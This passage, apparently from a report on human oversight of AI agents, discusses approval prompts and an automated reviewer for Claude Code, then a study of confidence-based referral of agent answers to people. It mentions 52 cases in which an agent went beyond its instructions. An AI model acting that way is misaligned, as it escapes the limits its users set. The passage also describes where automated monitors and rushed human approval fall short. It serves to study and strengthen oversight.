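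This is much stronger evidence than the 97%, but Anthropic was arguing for replacing prompts with an automated reviewer, and the testers weren't risking their own projects. People protecting their own files might check more carefully. People with deadlines, though, have more reason to rush than paid testers do, and one practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described often approving requests without much thought when in a rush.

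The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People refused only six that it would have let through, so requiring both to approve would have blocked 943. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, the automated reviewer missed 17%. Anthropic says it shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections may come from users changing their minds rather than catching errors. Still, people evidently object when an agent asks them less often and the answer affects what they get.

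### How many cases a person has to see

Asking people to check less often is safe only if they are asked about the right cases. Selective checking of bird features worked by asking about the uncertain ones, and the same idea applies to an agent's finished work. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much human review an agent needs to reach a set level of reliability in *READY or Not*.

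They tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital patients, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agents retrieved the records through software tools, not by reading a screen. Each gave an answer and a percentage for its confidence. Answers above a threshold went through, and the rest went to a person. If c is the share that goes through, a the accuracy of those answers, and h the share of referred cases that the person gets right, then

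reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified at a 76% target only if even the pessimistic end of its uncertainty range met that target.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of answers that went through | about 78% | about 84% |
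| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest h at which it still qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

(The accuracy of the answers that went through follows from the formula.)

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but Sonnet 5's confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4. With Sonnet 5, people would therefore have to review 96 fewer cases per 1,000, and the final results would be slightly more reliable.

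No clinician reviewed the referred cases in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would get 90% of them right, which looks optimistic if the reviewers see the agent's answer first. If half of the referred answers were wrong, and reviewers caught and fixed 54% of those (the detection rate in the Magentic-UI experiment) without changing any correct ones, they would get 77% of the referred cases right. Sonnet 5 would still qualify at that level, but GPT-5.4 would not.

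The amount of review also depends on how finely a system grades its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and no threshold met the reliability target without sending every case to a person. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate without review, and Qwen's confidence better predicted its errors. Yet meeting the target required review of 61.9% of Qwen's cases and 33.9% of MiniMax's. Qwen's nearest threshold overshot the target by 11 percentage points, so people would have had to review many more cases than necessary to meet it.
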